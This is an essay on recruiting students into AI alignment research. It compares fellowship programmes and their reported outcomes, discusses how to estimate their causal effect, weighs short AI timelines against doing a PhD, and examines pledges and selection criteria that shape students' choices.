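University alignment groups have most to offer students who are still drawn to academia. These groups can give a student a fundamental question, such as why a trained network behaves as it does in unfamiliar situations, and several years to work on it. A postdoc is unlikely to win back students who have lost interest in a faculty career, since most of them came to dislike the job itself. A permanent post as a research engineer might appeal to some of them.

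Non-profits may gain most from simply contacting people, since few of the AI graduates in CSET's survey had heard from one. A small non-profit cannot match company pay, but it can let researchers set their own agendas, which should appeal to people who wanted a faculty post and did not get one.

Companies can offer high pay, computing power and applied projects with clear goals. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, which suits students who care less about inventing their own. Alignment is a weaker match for students who want to bring technology to market, because much of the research does not lead to a product. They may be happier making models more capable, and some people trained in alignment do move into that work. In a 2024 MATS alumni survey, three people who had finished the full programme described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and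 one of those two also worked on alignment. Safety startups are an alternative for people with commercial interests, and about 10% of MATS alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded one that is still active.

Government institutes that test AI models set their researchers' tasks, as companies do, and can pay roughly what non-profits pay. Science students associated government laboratories with job security and fairly academic research. If machine learning students see these institutes the same way, they could attract people who like research but dislike the insecurity of academic careers. The institutes would have to give staff some time for their own research questions, or staff would find the job less academic than they had expected.

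### What current programmes offer and report

The main difference between the programmes is whether they support a PhD or a short period outside one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets out its terms in *Technical PhD Fellowships*, and the Cooperative AI Foundation sets out its terms for work on cooperation between AI systems in *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*.

| Programme | Who can apply | Length | Support |
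|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | PhD students planning AI existential safety research, and existing students without other funding for it | Five years, with possible extension | Tuition, $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Current PhD students and those starting in 2027 | One year, renewable | $7,000 for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity |
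| MATS, summer 2026 | People at various career stages | 12 weeks | $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing and meals |
| Anthropic Fellows | Engineers and researchers, with or without a PhD | Four months | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing |

Funding for whole PhDs has shrunk. FLI is not taking applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction, and it has not said when applications will reopen. The Cooperative AI Foundation will not pay tuition or living costs this year, so its fellows need another source of income.

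FLI names 15 recipients of its fellowship, eight of them from the class of 2022, and lists some of their papers. One recipient, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. FLI does not give figures on the others' jobs, and anyone who began a five-year PhD in 2022 would only now be nearing the end.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Between 25% and 50% of each cohort received an offer, though the company doesn't guarantee one. The fellowship therefore also serves as a way to evaluate potential hires, which helps the company but makes the program's results a poor guide to what the same training would do elsewhere.

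The best-known figure comes from MATS, which reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 64% of the 106 respondents whom MATS could assign to its more recent cohorts reported publishing something after the programme, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. The survey's employment figures are harder to use because MATS's summary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, while its table lists 83% to 100%.

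Only 123 people answered this survey. MATS had trained 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 programme, so well under half of alumni seem to have replied. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

Outcomes were more mixed for a small group of fellows from an earlier cohort, whom MATS offered an extension in spring 2024. By that December, 22% of them were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found a job, so a place on a selective programme did not guarantee employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. The market for safety researchers has grown since then, so these numbers may be out of date.

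### Selection and effect

A programme whose alumni mostly enter alignment may have changed very few careers. Suppose two fellowships each admit 100 people and spend $50,000 per person. The first admits people already committed to alignment, and the second admits able machine learning students who have barely considered it.

| Invented example | Committed applicants | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Enter alignment afterwards | 80 | 40 |
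| Would have entered anyway | 70 | 10 |
| Enter because of the fellowship | 10 | 30 |
| Cost per person who enters | $62,500 | $125,000 |
| Cost per person who would not otherwise have entered | $500,000 | $167,000 |

The first fellowship is twice as good as the second when judged by where its alumni work, but the second is three times as good when judged by the careers it changed. A funder who sees only where alumni work will therefore pick the wrong fellowship.

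Real programmes probably have some of the first fellowship's advantage. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. People who apply twice are likely to look for another way in if they fail again. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the application form also asked which AI safety courses and programmes people had taken and how long they had been engaged with the subject. The answers could show how committed applicants were beforehand, but not what they would have done without a place.

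Asking alumni what helped them does not settle the matter either. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A better résumé or reference may determine which applicant gets a job without increasing the number of people in alignment. If organisations would fill all 50 of their vacancies anyway, a fellow who gets one displaces someone else, and the gain is only the difference between what the two would contribute.

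Programmes could measure their effect with data they already hold. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. Those that discussed what would have happened otherwise relied on participants' guesses, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Yet all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep everyone's contact details, so they could compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly turned down.

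MATS is well placed to measure its effect on whether applicants later work in alignment, because each group of mentors ranks its applicants and makes offers from the top of the list. If 76% of applicants just above the cutoff later worked in alignment, compared with 68% of those just below it, the programme's estimated effect on people near the cutoff would be about eight percentage points. But with 50 people on each side, the margin of error would be about 17 points. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 600 people on each side, or 12 cohorts with 50 on each side. MATS could reach that precision sooner by including people further from the cutoff and adjusting for their scores, or by combining its data with other programmes' data.

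Rejected applicants who reapply and get in would make the comparison less reliable, since they also get the training. A lottery among applicants whom mentors rank about equally would be more reliable, but it would still need many applicants.

A fellowship can also add research by getting people into the field sooner. Suppose the 70 people in the first fellowship who would have entered anyway do so a year earlier because of it. If everyone then works for 20 years, the earlier start adds 70 years of research, and the ten people whom the fellowship brought in add 200. If human research matters for only two more years, the earlier start still adds 70 years, but the ten newcomers add only 20. A programme that mainly helps committed people start earlier is therefore worth much more to someone who expects powerful AI soon.

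### The argument from short timelines

A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2026 will graduate around 2031. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, students recruited in their first year will no longer be needed as researchers by the time they graduate.

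The forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

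The forecasters then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives a date in the summer or early autumn of 2027. Extending the growth in AI's reported boost to researchers' output gives mid-2028. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on information about the same company. The forecasters published quickly and say they may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

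Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, gave similar advice to young researchers in a talk at Stanford in June 2026. According to *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, he thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive within three years. He warned that a single prompt to a new model may soon outdo two years of someone's work, and that students should not assume the route from PhD to postdoc to tenure is safe. He advised them to choose topics that benefit as computing power grows, and recommended fields including interpretability, AI safety and governance.

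A common reply is that the most likely date is a bad guide to a career. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these forecasts are so uncertain that a person's fit with a particular PhD can easily matter more. Rough numbers show when this holds. Suppose someone who goes straight into alignment research produces one unit of useful work a year, while a PhD student produces half a unit a year for five years and two units a year afterwards. Suppose also that human research will matter for either one more year or 20.

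| Chance that it matters for only one year | Expected output, direct work | Expected output, PhD | How many times more valuable a year's work must be in the one-year case for direct work to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.6 | 13.3 | 17 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The PhD leads to more output in both rows because the 20-year case contributes so much to the total. But work done just before powerful AI arrives may be worth more than work done with plenty of time left, since few people are doing it and later research can build on it. For someone who is 90% sure that little time remains, skipping the PhD is the better choice if that work is more than about three times as valuable. The example also favors the PhD by assuming that it doubles a researcher's later output. If the increase were less than about 17%, direct work would produce more even with 20 years to go.

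Another reply is that PhD students do useful research long before they graduate. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) argues that their work may be needed to get from this year's AI to next year's. Isola, who teaches at MIT, tells students that they have more influence if they work in public than in secret. He also sees the PhD as unusually flexible: "If the frontier changes, you get to change with it." Students with a relaxed supervisor have more of this flexibility than those funded for a fixed project.

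Isola also expects human expertise in a subject to matter for a long time, because people will not simply trust AI, even if it becomes smarter than they are. Anthropic wants people who can judge what is worth doing, which gives some support to Gleave's argument for training research leads. But that judgement is close to the research taste that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match by the end of 2027. If they are right, the skill that makes a PhD worthwhile will soon stop being scarce.

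Some students can postpone the decision. Chughtai's *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) advises people with no firm plan after a programme such as MATS to apply for PhDs, because safety jobs are competitive and universities admit students only once a year. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* objects that a PhD is a commitment of three to seven years, and that machine learning and AI safety employers care more about good work than degrees. A student can quit, but that may be hard after moving cities and joining a group.

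Short timelines are a much weaker argument against recruiting people near the end of a PhD. A fifth-year student can start an alignment project within months, and a four-month fellowship would finish before the forecast date. Short timelines therefore favour late recruitment. A funder who takes them seriously but is unsure could fund both early and late recruitment, with more of the money going to people who can start now.

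### Influencing preferences that are still forming

Recruiters who approach first-year students are trying to influence people whose preferences will probably change anyway. That does not make early recruitment wrong, because students whom alignment organisations leave alone are still influenced by supervisors, who encourage academic careers more than any others, and by companies, which recruit heavily. It matters more whether an offer helps students find out what they want or makes it harder for them to act on what they find.

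FLI's fellowship requires fellows to agree to donate half of their gross pay to a mutually agreed charity if they join a company that FLI regards as racing to build artificial general intelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The condition covers jobs taken within two years of the end of the fellowship, including jobs on safety teams. A new student with five years of funding is therefore making a commitment about jobs up to seven years away. On a salary of $170,000, the donation would cost $85,000 a year before tax.

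FLI says it considers such moves harmful to humanity on balance and wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. Applicants can refuse the money, and fellows can still take such a job. But a student may later conclude that they could do the most good on a company's safety team, and the panel suggests that many will want to leave academia. The pledge would be easier to defend if FLI asked for it near graduation, when students know more about themselves, though by then they would have less reason to agree.

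Smaller grants put less pressure on students to stay with a research topic after they change their minds about it. The Cooperative AI Foundation renews its fellowship each year only if the student's research stays focused on cooperative AI. A fellow who moves to another topic loses budgets worth $7,600 a year, which is unpleasant but should not end a PhD. The same rule on a grant that paid tuition and rent could keep a student working on a problem they no longer believed in.

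Selection can also reward students for holding particular beliefs. MATS gave summer 2026 applicants a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, because it wants people who work on AI safety for the right reasons. The composite score for applicants to its empirical track excluded this measure and counted research, technical and soft skills instead. That seems wise, since applicants who know that agreement helps will claim to agree even if they don't. An organisation may fairly ask whether a student cares about AI safety, but a student who disagrees about which risks are largest may have thought just as hard about the problem.

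Students also deserve an accurate estimate of their chances. Those in the chemistry survey greatly overestimated their chance of getting a faculty post. An alignment programme encourages the same mistake if it advertises its successful alumni without saying how many people answered the alumni survey.

A recruiter who expects AI to replace researchers in 2027 has a sincere reason to tell students to leave their PhDs, but if the forecast is wrong, most of the harm falls on the students. A leave of absence for a four-month fellowship would let them start alignment work at once and still return to the PhD.
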